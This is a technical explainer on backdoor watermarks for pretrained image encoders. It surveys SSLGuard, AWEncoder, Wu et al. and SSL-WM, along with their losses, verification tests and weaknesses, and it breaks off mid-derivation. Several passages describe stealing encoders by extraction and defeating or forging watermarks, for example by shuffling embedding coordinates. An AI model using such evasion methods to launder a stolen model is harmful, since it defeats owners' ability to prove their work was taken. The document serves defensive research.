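# Backdoor-based watermarking of pretrained self-supervised image encoders

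## Image encoders, how they are stolen, and what a backdoor watermark is

A pretrained image encoder is a neural network that turns an image into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers that other programs can use for many different tasks. This vector is called the image's *embedding*. Training a good encoder costs much more than copying one, so since 2022 researchers have proposed ways for owners to secretly mark their encoders and recognise them later inside someone else's product. Many of these marks are *backdoors*, which are planted behaviours that appear only when the input image carries a particular added pattern, the *trigger*. A backdoor that owners plant to identify their encoder is a *backdoor watermark*. To check a suspect system, the owner sends it images with the trigger and tests statistically whether the planted behaviour appears, a process called *verification*.

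### Encoders, embeddings and contrastive training

An embedding is useful because of where it lies relative to other embeddings. Pictures with similar content should get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors after scaling both to length one. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

Self-supervised learning produces such vectors from unlabelled images. In SimCLR, the method that Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) introduced in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, each training step starts from a batch of $N$ images. Random cropping, colour distortion and blurring give two altered views of each image, so $2N$ views in all. The encoder turns every view into an embedding $h$, and a small extra network, the projection head, turns $h$ into a second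 vector $z$. For two views $i$ and $j$ of the same image, the loss is

$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

where sim is cosine similarity, $k$ runs over all $2N$ views except $i$ itself, and $\tau$, the temperature, sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity. The loss falls when $z_i$ resembles its partner $z_j$ and rises when $z_i$ resembles views of other images. At the default batch size of 4,096, each view has one partner and 8,190 views to stand apart from. Colour distortion turns out to be essential. Two crops of one photograph usually share a colour distribution, so without it the network can match them by colour alone and learn little about content. Once training ends, the projection head goes in the bin and the encoder stays.

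This procedure uses no labels, which causes problems for watermarking later. Two related methods are MoCo, which compares each view with a long queue of embeddings from earlier batches, and BYOL, which trains one network to predict the output of a slowly updated copy of itself, without comparing different images. Most experiments on encoder watermarks use encoders trained with one of these three methods.

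*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, which applies the same contrastive idea to pictures and their captions. CLIP trains an image encoder and a text encoder together on 400 million image–text pairs from the internet. In a batch of $N$ pairs, training raises the cosine similarity of the $N$ true pairings and lowers that of the $N^2 - N$ false ones. The two encoders can then classify pictures without further training. The user embeds a phrase such as "a photo of a dog" for each class and picks the phrase whose embedding is closest to the picture's. The best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy this way on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes, without using any of its 1.28 million labelled training examples. Because captions are a form of supervision, CLIP is not strictly self-supervised,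 but the watermarking literature generally groups it with self-supervised encoders.

Most users build on top of an encoder. A *downstream classifier* takes the embedding as input and learns one task from labelled examples. Its builder can leave the encoder frozen and train only the new part, which may be very small. *DINOv3*, a 2025 technical report by Siméoni, Vo and colleagues at Meta, describes a self-supervised encoder with 7 billion parameters that can be used frozen for tasks from object detection to segmentation. *Rethinking Cross-Generator Image Forgery Detection through DINOv3* (2025) adds a detector of AI-generated images to that frozen encoder. The detector has 8,194 trainable parameters (two classes times an embedding of 4,096 numbers, plus two offsets), and training it took under five minutes on one graphics card.

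The alternative is fine-tuning, in which training also adjusts the encoder's own weights. This takes more computation, but still not much. In *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026), a study of wildlife cameras in the UK, adapting Meta's earlier DINOv2 encoder took about 44 minutes a run, and Meta had already paid for the pretraining. The choice matters for a watermark because fine-tuning changes some of the weights the owner marked, whereas freezing the encoder preserves them all. In either case, the usual measure of an encoder's quality is the accuracy of the resulting classifier, called *downstream accuracy*.

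### Three forms of theft

Two of the three forms begin with a *direct copy*, the theft of the encoder's weights. According to *SSL-WM* (Lv, Li and colleagues, 2022), for example, a cloud provider that hosts the encoder may take it, an administrator may collude with outsiders, or malware may extract the file. In one form, the thief runs the copy as an embedding service, which accepts images and returns vectors. Google sells a legitimate service of this kind, announced in *Gemini Embedding 2* (Choi and Duerig, 2026), which returns 3,072 numbers per input by default. In the other, the thief trains a downstream classifier on the stolen encoder and sells only the classifier's answers, so customers never see an embedding.

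The remaining form of theft, *model extraction*, needs no access to the weights. The thief pays to use the real service, sends it a large number of pictures, and trains a new network to reproduce the vectors it returns. This new network, called a *surrogate encoder*, contains none of the owner's weights, so it acquires the watermark only if training on those vectors also transfers the planted behaviour.

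*SSLGuard* (Cong, He and Zhang, 2022) estimates that pretraining a BYOL encoder with the common ResNet-50 architecture cost $5,713.92 and stealing it cost $72.49, a ratio of about 79 to 1. The pretraining figure covers a single successful run on 32 rented Nvidia V100 cards for 72 hours, or $2.48 per card-hour. The stealing figure includes $50 for querying the encoder with 50,000 images, at $1 per thousand, a rate taken from Amazon's image-recognition service. The remaining $22.49 pays for between seven and eight hours on one A100 card to train a surrogate with the larger ResNet-101 architecture. Stealing the encoder with a ResNet-50 surrogate cost $64.28.

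Neither figure includes salaries, image collection or failed attempts. The owner bears most of those costs, so the true gap is probably wider than 79 to 1. The ResNet-50 surrogate came close to the original mainly on a task that resembled the thief's queries, which were 50,000 pictures from STL-10, a ten-class photograph dataset. Classifiers built on the surrogate reached 94.6% accuracy on STL-10, against 94.8% for the original. On CIFAR-10, another ten-class dataset, they reached 76.9%, against 85.5% for the original.

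Queries have since become cheaper. Google's list price for an image embedding was $0.00012 in May 2026, so 50,000 queries would cost $6 instead of $50. The BYOL encoder trained on ImageNet was modest even in 2022, and larger encoders cost far more to train. *ArmSSL* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) estimates that training on the scale of SEER, a Meta encoder that learned from a billion unlabelled images, costs more than $500,000 in the cloud. The largest of CLIP's ResNet encoders trained for 18 days on 592 V100s, which would cost about $634,000 at the hourly rate implied by the BYOL estimate. However, 50,000 queries might not be enough to copy an encoder of that size. A thief who takes the weights pays for neither queries nor training.

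### The classifier watermark of 2018

The idea of using a backdoor as proof of ownership is several years older than encoder watermarks. In *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018) worked with ordinary image classifiers, which assign each picture one of a fixed set of labels. Security researchers already knew that a malicious trainer could make such a network give chosen wrong answers to chosen inputs, and Adi and colleagues proposed that owners do the same to their own networks.

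They picked 100 abstract images unrelated to the classifier's task and gave each a random label, such as "automobile". During training they added two of these labelled images to every batch, so that the network memorised them while learning its main task. They did this both when training from scratch and as extra training on a finished model. To check a suspect classifier, the owner sends it the 100 images and counts how many answers match the secret labels.

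On CIFAR-10, an unmarked classifier matched 7 of the 100 labels, close to the 10 expected from guessing among ten classes, while the watermarked classifiers matched all 100. The watermark did not measurably reduce accuracy on ordinary test pictures, which was 93.4% without it and 93.8% with it for classifiers trained from scratch. Matching all 100 is strong evidence because the labels are arbitrary. If an unrelated ten-class model's answers were random with respect to the list, its probability of matching all 100 would be one in $10^{100}$.

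Anyone with a copy of a classifier could also fake such a list by feeding the classifier 100 unusual pictures, recording its answers, and presenting the pairs as secret. Adi and colleagues therefore require the owner to publish a cryptographic commitment to the images and labels before any dispute, for example on a time-stamped public ledger. The commitment hides the images and labels until the owner reveals them, and the owner cannot change them after publishing it.

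In this scheme the trigger is a whole picture. Most encoder watermarks instead use a pattern that the owner adds to ordinary pictures, but the owner still plants a backdoor, waits for a suspected copy to appear, and then queries it.

### Why it does not carry over to encoders

The 2018 watermark is a list of trigger images and their labels. An encoder outputs a vector, and self-supervised training uses no class labels such as "automobile", so the owner has no class to assign to the trigger images.

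A classifier built on the encoder does have labels, but the encoder's owner does not know which ones. The classifier might sort traffic signs, house numbers or tissue samples, and it may not exist yet when the owner has to embed the watermark. A classifier that recognises 43 kinds of German traffic sign cannot answer "automobile" to any query. BadEncoder, an early backdoor attack on encoders, avoided this problem by assuming that the attacker knew the downstream task. *Watermarking Pre-trained Encoders in Contrastive Learning* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2022) rules it out as a watermark for that reason.

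The owner watermarks an encoder by training it to produce unusual embedding vectors for images that contain a trigger. To check for the watermark, the owner either inspects those vectors directly or relies on them to disrupt the predictions of any classifier built on the encoder.

### Embedding access and label access

The verifier's kind of access depends on what the suspect system returns. With *embedding access*, the verifier sees the output vectors, as a customer of an embedding service would. SSLGuard, for example, extracts a secret vector from them. With *label access*, the verifier sees only the output of a downstream classifier, which is a label or, at best, the classifier's confidence in each class. Confidences can shift a lot before the top label changes. Wu and colleagues' verification needs only labels, whereas Jiang and colleagues' needs the confidences.

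Verifying a watermark is much harder with label access, because the classifier reduces the thousands of numbers in an embedding to a handful, or to one word. Fine-tuning may also have distorted the embeddings. Jiang and colleagues add that the owner, not knowing the classifier's task, may send pictures that fit none of its categories. A scheme that requires embedding access cannot work here at all, because the owner never sees the embeddings.

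An owner with access to a suspect encoder's embeddings can recognise an unaltered copy without a watermark, by sending the same picture to both encoders and comparing the vectors. However, any fine-tuning spoils the exact match, and a match shows only that the two encoders share an origin. Lv and colleagues make this second objection to "fingerprinting" methods, which identify related models without planting anything in them, because the thief can run the same comparison and claim to be the victim. A watermark is meant to settle who came first by using a secret that only the true owner could have planted.

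### What a scheme has to achieve

Adi and colleagues wrote their requirements as formal games between an owner and an attacker. Later papers on encoders state theirs more loosely, and their lists differ, but five requirements cover most of them.

The watermark must leave the encoder as useful as before. The owner cannot test every future task, so researchers build classifiers on both the clean and the watermarked encoder for a few standard datasets and compare their accuracy. Cong and colleagues used four small, fairly easy tasks, so passing is encouraging but does not show that the encoder stays as useful for everything a customer might do.

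Verification must also reliably detect stolen copies without accusing an *independent encoder*, one whose makers never used the owner's model. Lowering the threshold for calling an encoder stolen catches more stolen copies but also produces more false accusations. The risk of a false accusation is harder to judge for encoders than for the 2018 classifiers. An independent classifier would not label 100 abstract images according to the owner's random list, but independent encoders are often trained on the same public images with the same method, and any of them may produce unusual outputs when an image has a strange pattern in its corner. Only tests on many independent encoders can show how often that happens.

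The watermark must also survive tampering. The thief may fine-tune the encoder, prune it (delete some of its weights) or try to overwrite the watermark with another. Setting every weight to zero would remove any watermark but ruin the model, so Adi and colleagues count only attacks that keep the model accurate and take far fewer resources than training a new one. Wu and colleagues likewise assume that the thief lacks the resources to alter the encoder completely, since a thief who had them would have no reason to steal it. Adi and colleagues leave open how much change makes it a different model. As a working rule, they let the owner claim a model that still performs well on both the ordinary test pictures and the trigger set.

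The last requirement is resistance to forgery. A *forged watermark* is a trigger that passes verification but was made by someone other than the owner. The 2018 definitions cover an attacker who prepares a key hoping it will work on models they haven't yet seen, and one who knows the owner's published commitment but not the secret behind it. If an attacker already has the encoder and searches it for a pattern that works, the owner's protection is the date on the commitment. Wu and colleagues require uniqueness, preserved function and robustness, but not resistance to forgery. When Lv and colleagues compared the available schemes, Wu's was the one they marked as vulnerable to forgery.

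## Watermarks read from an encoder's embeddings

SSLGuard (Cong et al., 2022) hides a secret vector in an encoder's embeddings, which have 2,048 numbers each for a ResNet-50. The owner trains the encoder so that a private decoder network can recover this vector from the embeddings of images with a trigger.

### The three parts of SSLGuard's key

The owner keeps a set of triggered images, the decoder and the secret vector. For each encoder they marked, Cong and colleagues took 100 photographs from ImageNet, 20 from each of five classes, and added the trigger with the formula

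$$x' = (1 - M) \circ x + M \circ T$$

where $x$ is the photograph, $T$ is the trigger pattern and $\circ$ multiplies two images pixel by pixel. $M$ is a mask of zeros and ones. Where the mask is 0 the photograph stays as it was, and where it is 1 the trigger replaces it. The mask covers 35% of the picture, so anyone looking at a triggered image would notice. In a check on the BYOL encoder, masks covering 5% and 50% worked about as well. The pattern itself starts as random noise, and training then adjusts it along with the decoder.

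The decoder $G$ is a small three-layer network that turns an embedding into a vector of 256 numbers, the same length as the secret vector $s$. To test an encoder $E$ on an image $x$, the owner computes the decoded vector $G(E(x))$ and measures its cosine similarity to $s$.

### The three losses

Marking starts from a finished encoder $F$ and produces a marked version $F_*$. Three losses guide the training. The *correlated loss* is

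$$L_{\mathrm{corr}}(D, E) = -\frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \mathrm{sim}(G(E(x)), s)$$

where $D$ is a set of images and sim is cosine similarity. It falls as the decoded vectors turn towards the secret vector. Applied to the triggered images and the marked encoder, it plants the watermark.

The *uncorrelated loss* keeps the secret from appearing where it should not:

$$L_{\mathrm{uncorr}}(D, E) = \left( \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \mathrm{sim}(G(E(x)), s) \right)^2$$

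This loss is smallest when the average cosine similarity between the decoded vectors and the secret $s$ is zero. Training applies it to ordinary images on both encoders, and to triggered images on the original, unmarked encoder. Without it, the decoder could satisfy the correlated loss by producing $s$ for every input, and the test would flag every encoder as stolen. The formula squares the average instead of averaging the squares, so the loss would also be zero if half the cosines were 0.6 and the other half −0.6. It therefore does not guarantee that each decoded vector is far from the secret, although none of the unmarked encoders in the experiments came close to passing the watermark test.

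The *embedding-match loss* protects the encoder's usefulness:

$$L_{\mathrm{match}}(D, E_1, E_2) = -\frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \mathrm{sim}(E_1(x), E_2(x))$$

It compares the embeddings that two encoders give for the same pictures. For the original and marked encoders, Cong and colleagues computed it on 50,000 unlabelled pictures from STL-10. The marked encoder's total loss is

$$L_w = L_{\mathrm{match}}(D_t, F, F_*) + L_{\mathrm{uncorr}}(D_t, F_*) + L_{\mathrm{corr}}(D_v, F_*)$$

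where $D_t$ is the set of ordinary pictures and $D_v$ the set of triggered ones. In other words, the marked encoder should behave like the original on ordinary pictures and reveal the secret only on triggered ones. Each training step updates the trigger and decoder first and the marked encoder afterwards. A third network, the *shadow encoder*, also takes part, to help the watermark carry over to surrogates.

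### From cosines to a verdict

The owner sends the 100 triggered images to the suspect service, decodes the embeddings and counts how many decoded vectors have a cosine above 0.5 with the secret vector. This share is the *watermark rate*:

$$\mathrm{WR} = \frac{1}{|D_v|} \sum_{x \in D_v} \mathbb{1}\left[ \mathrm{sim}(G(E(x)), s) > 0.5 \right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The owner declares the encoder a copy if the watermark rate is above 0.5, which means at least 51 of the 100 images must match. This threshold is separate from the 0.5 threshold that decides whether a single image matches.

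The threshold for a single image relies on the fact that few directions in a high-dimensional space lie close to any given one. A cosine above 0.5 means two vectors lie within 60 degrees of each other. A third of all directions in a plane lie that close to a given direction, and a quarter do in three dimensions. Hardly any do in 256 dimensions, because almost all are nearly perpendicular to it.

If we rotate the coordinate axes so that the secret vector points along the first axis, its cosine with a random vector $u$ of length one is the first coordinate of $u$. The squares of the 256 coordinates add up to 1 and all the coordinates have the same distribution, so each square averages 1/256. Each coordinate averages zero because each value is as likely as its negative. The cosine therefore has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1/256} = 1/16$, or 0.0625, and a threshold of 0.5 lies eight standard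 deviations from zero.

The theorem that Cong and colleagues cite for this comes from Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*. For two random directions in $p$ dimensions, the angle $\theta$ between them has the density

$$h(\theta) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi}} \, \frac{\Gamma(p/2)}{\Gamma((p-1)/2)} \, (\sin\theta)^{p-2}$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The sine is 1 at 90 degrees and smaller everywhere else, and raising it to the power 254 makes the density negligible except close to 90 degrees. Adding up the density from 0 to 60 degrees gives a probability of about $6 \times 10^{-18}$.

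That number supports 0.5 as a sensible threshold, but it is not the probability of a false accusation, because it assumes that the decoded vector points in a random direction. The decoder is a trained network with roughly 1.2 million weights, and its outputs may point in some directions more often than others, whichever encoder supplies the embeddings.

The 100 images also can't be treated as statistically independent tests whose probabilities multiply, because they all carry the same trigger over a third of their area and pass through the same encoder and decoder. Jiang and colleagues found that in encoders marked with SSLGuard, the cosine similarity between the embeddings of two triggered images reached 0.99, compared with 0.85 for clean images of the same class. An independent encoder hasn't been trained on the trigger, so its embeddings may be less similar, but they will still be related.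 If one decoded vector landed near the secret by accident, many of the others probably would too.

*RandMark* (Chistyakova and Pautov, 2026) still relies on the independence assumption. It marks CLIP and DINOv2 encoders with a related design, in which a decoder recovers a 32-bit message from the embeddings of secret images. The paper estimates from a sample of independent models how often the message's bits match by chance, which is a better foundation than assuming random directions. But its bound on false detections treats the secret images as independent draws.

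### What SSLGuard achieved

Cong and colleagues marked three publicly available ResNet-50 encoders, trained on ImageNet with SimCLR, MoCo v2 and BYOL. The watermark rate was 1.00 for each marked encoder and 0.00 for each original.

Training included a loss that pushed the original encoder's decoded vectors away from the secret. A rate of 0.00 on that encoder therefore shows that training worked, but not how the decoder behaves with an encoder that wasn't used in training.

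A second test comes closer to that, because its mismatched pairs applied the decoder to encoders that had played no part in its training. Cong and colleagues tried each of the three keys on each of the three marked encoders. The three matching pairs gave 1.00 and the six mismatched pairs gave 0.00. Even if the six mismatched results were fully independent, they would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true false-match rate as high as 39%. They also involve only three encoders, all with the same architecture and the same pretraining images.

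The watermark had little effect on downstream accuracy. With the SimCLR encoder, no task lost more than 0.9 percentage points. With MoCo v2, the change ranged from a loss of 1.1 points on CIFAR-10 to a gain of 1.6 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. With BYOL, accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, did not change. Changes this small are probably mostly noise from training the classifiers.

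Watermarking took 17.5 hours for SimCLR, 17.36 for MoCo v2 and 10.70 for BYOL. Cong and colleagues report these times as 29%, 8% and 15% of pretraining time, but the percentages don't account for differences in hardware. Watermarking used a single A100, while pretraining BYOL used 32 V100s. At the A100 price Cong and colleagues quote, $2.934 an hour, watermarking the BYOL encoder cost about $31, or roughly half a percent of its pretraining cost. Checking a suspect encoder takes about two seconds.

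A thief who runs the copy as a service can also alter the incoming images or the outgoing embeddings. Adding random noise to the images left the watermark rate at 1.00. Adding noise to the embeddings lowered the rate, but it stayed above 0.5 for all three encoders, even at a noise level that cut accuracy on STL-10 from 94.0% to 90.5%. Cutting off decimal places defeated verification only when the service dropped all of them from the MoCo v2 embeddings, which left accuracy on STL-10 at 10%, the same as guessing.

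These tests leave out an easier attack, in which the thief shuffles the 2,048 numbers in every embedding into the same new order. Customers would lose nothing, because shuffling preserves the cosine between any two embeddings and a classifier can learn from the numbers in any order. But the decoder needs each number in its original position. An owner who suspected shuffling could probably undo it by sending ordinary pictures to both encoders and matching up the positions. SSLGuard does not include this step before verification.

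Cong and colleagues also tried to remove the watermark by pruning the encoder and overwriting the watermark with another. Both attacks change the encoder's weights instead of its inputs and outputs.

### AWEncoder, a watermark that cancels a disturbance

With SSLGuard, the owner looks for an unusual reaction to the trigger. *AWEncoder* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) instead uses a trigger that disturbs the unmarked encoder, and the watermark is the marked encoder's lack of reaction to it.

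The trigger is an *adversarial perturbation*, a faint pattern that someone calculates specifically to mislead a network. It covers the whole picture, but no pixel value may change by more than 15, presumably on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The owner picks one secret picture as the key image. In the experiments it was a photograph of a plane. With the encoder's weights fixed, the owner then adjusts the perturbation $w$ to minimise

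$$L_{\mathrm{adv}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[ 1 - \mathrm{sim}(E(x + w), E(x_{\mathrm{key}})) \right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}_x$ means the average over a set of training pictures. As this loss falls, adding $w$ to any picture moves its embedding towards that of the plane. At this stage the encoder is still unmarked, and the owner has only found a pattern that fools it.

The owner then resumes training the encoder, this time with $w$ fixed, on the combined loss $L_{\mathrm{con}} + 40\,L_{\mathrm{wat}}$. The first term is the ordinary contrastive loss, which keeps the encoder useful. The second is

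$$L_{\mathrm{wat}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[ \mathrm{KL}\big(\sigma(E(x)), \sigma(E(x + w))\big) \right]$$

Here $\sigma$ is the softmax function, which turns a vector into a list of positive numbers that add up to 1, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far two such lists differ and is 0 when they are identical. Minimising this term makes the encoder give nearly the same embedding with and without the perturbation, which changed the embedding much more before this training.

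With embedding access, the owner sends the encoder 1,000 pictures, each with and without the perturbation, and averages the KL divergence between each picture's two embeddings. A low average indicates a copy. Zhang and colleagues call this the "white-box" case, although the test needs only the encoder's outputs and not its weights. With label access, the owner sends 1,000 pictures to the downstream classifier both ways and counts how often the perturbation changes the label. Few changes indicate a copy. The pictures for this test should suit the classifier's task, so the owner has to know that task when verifying the watermark, but not when planting it.

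With access to embeddings, the average divergence fell sharply after marking, from 101.0 to 0.4 for SimCLR and from 1.6 to 0.003 for MoCo v2. No single threshold would suit both methods. When Zhang and colleagues tested the marked MoCo v2 encoder with a wrong perturbation, built around a picture of a dog, it scored 0.1. That is clearly too high to count as a match for MoCo v2, but it is lower than the 0.4 that the marked SimCLR encoder scored with the correct perturbation. The owner would have to set a threshold for each kind of encoder, and Zhang and colleagues do not give any values.

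A journal version, *AWEncoder* (2023), replaces the KL divergence in this test with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which has a fixed maximum and so puts scores from different encoders on a common scale. It also subtracts both scores from 1, so that a high score now indicates a copy. Its further experiments used other planes, a cat and a dog as key images, and the choice of image made little difference.

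With label access, the perturbation changed most of the labels from unmarked encoders but few of those from marked encoders. The SimCLR encoder in these tests was pretrained on ImageNet and the MoCo v2 encoder on CIFAR-10.

| Encoder | Downstream task | Accuracy before and after marking | Labels changed, unmarked | Labels changed, marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | ImageNet (10 classes) | 74.5%, 71.1% | 69.5% | 3.9% |
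| SimCLR | Traffic signs | 77.8%, 75.5% | 83.2% | 11.1% |
| SimCLR | STL-10 | 64.7%, 61.2% | 86.3% | 6.1% |
| MoCo v2 | ImageNet (10 classes) | 72.3%, 69.9% | 67.6% | 5.7% |
| MoCo v2 | Traffic signs | 82.9%, 82.7% | 84.3% | 10.9% |
| MoCo v2 | STL-10 | 64.2%, 63.4% | 80.5% | 6.9% |

Marking an encoder lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 3.5 points. The largest drop was greater than those reported for SSLGuard, but the two sets of experiments used different encoders, so the comparison is rough. Zhang and colleagues also tested the earlier watermark by Wu and colleagues on the same six tasks. AWEncoder separated marked from unmarked encoders by a wider margin on all six, with the difference ranging from 1.7 to 15.9 points.

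These comparisons are weak because the unmarked encoder is always the one for which the owner calculated the perturbation, and the perturbation should disturb that encoder most. It may disturb an independent encoder less. If so, that encoder's embeddings and labels would barely change, and the test would count this as evidence of theft. A watermark that consists of a missing reaction is especially prone to this mistake, because an independent encoder could lack the reaction for many other reasons. For example, its developers may have trained it to resist perturbations in general.

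In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues calculated a perturbation on a ResNet-50 encoder and applied it to their marked ResNet-18 encoders. It changed 66.7% of the traffic-sign labels with SimCLR and 60.3% with MoCo v2. Perturbations can therefore carry over from one encoder to another, at least within the same family of architectures. The secret perturbation would probably disturb many independent encoders too, although Zhang and colleagues did not test that directly.

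In the same experiments, the marked encoders were immune only to the exact perturbation they had trained with. The perturbation built around the dog changed 70.6% of the traffic-sign labels with SimCLR, and a stronger version of the plane perturbation, with a limit of 20 instead of 15, changed 80.6%. The published test uses only the secret perturbation, so it cannot distinguish a stolen encoder from a generally robust one. An owner could improve the test by also sending several decoy perturbations. A stolen encoder should resist only the secret perturbation, whereas a generally robust encoder should resist them all.

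### SSLGuard behind a classifier

AWEncoder has a test for labels, but SSLGuard doesn't, because its decoder works only on embeddings. Lv and colleagues checked whether the trigger still visibly affects the labels.

The SSL-WM paper used SSLGuard's published code to mark ResNet-18 encoders, built classifiers on them for four tasks, and applied SSL-WM's verification test. The test computes an *outlier index*, which is high when a classifier's labels for triggered images are much less varied than its labels for clean ones. An index above 3 counts as proof of a copy. SSLGuard's watermark scored −0.675 on CIFAR-10, −0.674 on CINIC-10 (a larger dataset with the same ten classes), 0.305 on traffic signs and 3.512 on STL-10, so it passed only on STL-10, and narrowly. SSL-WM's own watermark scored between 47 and 89 on the same tasks.

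The comparison favours SSL-WM because Lv and colleagues designed the test for a watermark that gathers all triggered images under one label, and SSLGuard's losses do not optimise for that. SSLGuard's trigger also covered only 1.56% of the picture in this test. It covered 35% in the original experiments by Cong and colleagues, and the smallest mask they tried covered 5%.

The result is also hard to reconcile with the cosine of 0.99 that Jiang and colleagues measured between SSLGuard's triggered embeddings. A classifier that receives nearly identical vectors should give nearly all of them the same label, which would raise the outlier index. Differences in how the two groups trained their encoders may explain the conflict, but neither group reports measuring both the embeddings and the labels on the same marked encoder, which would settle it. Even if the labels were uniform, they would show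 only that the trigger has a strong effect. Checking for the secret vector, which ties the watermark to its owner, would still require the embeddings.

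## Watermarks read from a downstream classifier's labels

When a thief sells only the labels from a classifier built on the stolen encoder, the owner needs a trigger that changes an image's embedding enough to change its label. A large enough change will usually do this, because the embedding is the classifier's only input.

The simplest downstream classifier is a single layer that computes a score for each class from the embedding and returns the class with the highest score. This divides the space of embeddings into regions, one for each class. Its builder trains it on ordinary pictures, but the regions cover the whole space, so a triggered picture also gets a label. The owner can't choose that label in advance, but can influence it by moving the picture's embedding. Wu and colleagues' watermark moves the embeddings of triggered pictures far from where they would normally lie, so that their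 labels change. SSL-WM moves them close together, so that they share a label.

### Moving triggered pictures away

Wu and colleagues start from a finished encoder $F$ and train a marked copy $F_*$ on a set $D$ of the owner's unlabelled pretraining images. They turn each image $x$ into a triggered image $x'$ by pasting a pattern of 10 by 10 pixels into the bottom-right corner. Their patterns were a white square, a green square and a green cross. The loss that plants the watermark is

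$$L_u = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \mathrm{sim}(F(x), F_*(x'))$$

where sim is cosine similarity. It falls as the marked encoder's embedding of the triggered picture turns away from the original encoder's embedding of the clean one. In principle the two vectors could end up pointing in opposite directions, with a cosine of −1. But a standard ResNet's embeddings contain no negative numbers, so the cosine between two of them cannot fall below 0. For these encoders, the most the loss can do is make the two vectors perpendicular.

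A second loss, $L_p$, keeps the embeddings of clean pictures close to their original values. It has the same formula as SSLGuard's embedding-match loss, applied to $F$ and $F_*$ on the pictures in $D$. Training minimises $L_u + 0.5\,L_p$ and uses dropout, which switches off random neurons at each step, so that the watermark depends less on particular neurons that a thief might alter.

To test a suspect classifier $C$, the owner collects a set $V$ of pictures that suit its task and sends each one with and without the trigger. The owner declares the classifier a copy if

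$$\frac{1}{|V|} \sum_{x \in V} \mathbb{1}\left[ C(x) \neq C(x') \right] > T$$

The left side is the share of pictures whose label changes. The owner doesn't need to know the correct labels, because the rule only compares the classifier's two labels for each picture. $T$ is a threshold, but Wu and colleagues don't give its value.

The experiments used a SimCLR encoder pretrained on CIFAR-10 and a MoCo v2 encoder pretrained on ImageNet, with downstream classifiers for STL-10, traffic signs and house numbers. The "wrong trigger" column gives the share of labels that changed when the classifier built on the watermarked encoder was given images with a pattern other than the watermark's trigger.

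| Encoder | Downstream task | Labels changed, unmarked | Labels changed, marked | Labels changed, marked, wrong trigger | Accuracy before and after marking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | STL-10 | 22.1% | 91.8% | 8.3% | 76.1%, 76.1% |
| SimCLR | Traffic signs | 37.4% | 93.4% | 22.3% | 81.4%, 82.4% |
| SimCLR | House numbers | 54.9% | 80.1% | 41.9% | 66.8%, 66.2% |
| MoCo v2 | STL-10 | 7.0% | 90.5% | 8.2% | 89.2%, 90.7% |
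| MoCo v2 | Traffic signs | 12.5% | 93.9% | 9.3% | 76.0%, 76.1% |
| MoCo v2 | House numbers | 4.5% | 84.4% | 2.2% | 79.4%, 77.3% |

Marked encoders are easy to recognise with MoCo v2, where the trigger changed at most 12.5% of an unmarked classifier's labels and at least 84.4% of a marked one's. With SimCLR, however, the trigger changed more than half of the labels on house numbers even though the encoder had no watermark. An owner who had seen only the MoCo v2 results might reasonably set the threshold halfway between the two groups, at about 48%, and would then wrongly conclude that this classifier used a marked encoder. Any threshold between 55% and 80% separates all twelve results, but the owner would have to know this range before the dispute.

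Sending more pictures would not help much. With 1,000 pictures, a rate near 55% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the uncertainty comes mostly from differences between classifiers. The house-number classifier was only 66.8% accurate, and when a classifier's confidence is often low, covering part of the picture with any pattern may change the predicted label. The pattern is also fairly large for small images, filling almost 10% of a 32-by-32-pixel picture, the size used in CIFAR-10, but only 0.2% of one at ImageNet's usual 224 by 224.

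Picture size is probably not the whole explanation. When Zhang and colleagues tested the same watermark, they swapped the datasets, pretraining SimCLR on ImageNet and MoCo v2 on CIFAR-10. Classifiers on the unmarked SimCLR encoder were still more sensitive: the trigger changed 25.5% to 31.7% of their labels, compared with 14.0% to 21.3% for MoCo v2. The other results support the original findings. The trigger changed 81.5% to 91.6% of the labels from marked encoders, and marking lowered accuracy by at most 2.2 points.

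In both studies, as in AWEncoder's tests, the unmarked encoder was the owner's encoder before marking, so the results do not show how independent encoders react to the pattern. Lv and colleagues also found that an attacker can forge this watermark by searching for another pattern that changes labels.

The two losses require triggered pictures to leave their normal positions but do not determine where they go. An easy solution is for the network to send them all to roughly the same place. Jiang and colleagues describe the watermark as having this effect, and say that classifiers tend to put all triggered pictures in one class. If ten classes are equally common and every triggered picture gets the same label, 90% of the labels change, because one picture in ten already had that label. The rates measured on STL-10, 91.8% and 90.5%, are consistent with this.

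### Gathering triggered pictures at one point

SSL-WM makes this clustering the explicit goal. The owner trains the encoder $E$ on the combined loss $L_{\mathrm{utility}} + \lambda L_{\mathrm{wm}}$, where $L_{\mathrm{utility}}$ is the ordinary pretraining loss of whichever method the owner uses, such as SimCLR's contrastive loss, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the watermark. The watermark loss is

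$$L_{\mathrm{wm}} = -\sum_{i \neq j} \mathrm{sim}(E(x'_i), E(x'_j))$$

where $x'_i$ and $x'_j$ are two different pictures carrying the same trigger. Minimising it raises the cosine similarity between every pair of triggered pictures, whatever they show. An encoder that gave every picture the same embedding would also minimise $L_{\mathrm{wm}}$, but it would be useless, and the pretraining loss prevents it.

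In an early version of the paper, Lv and colleagues present this formula as an improvement on a simpler one, which minimises the variance of the triggered embeddings. The two are closely related. Let $u_1, \dots, u_n$ be the triggered embeddings after scaling each to length one, and $\bar{u}$ their average. Then

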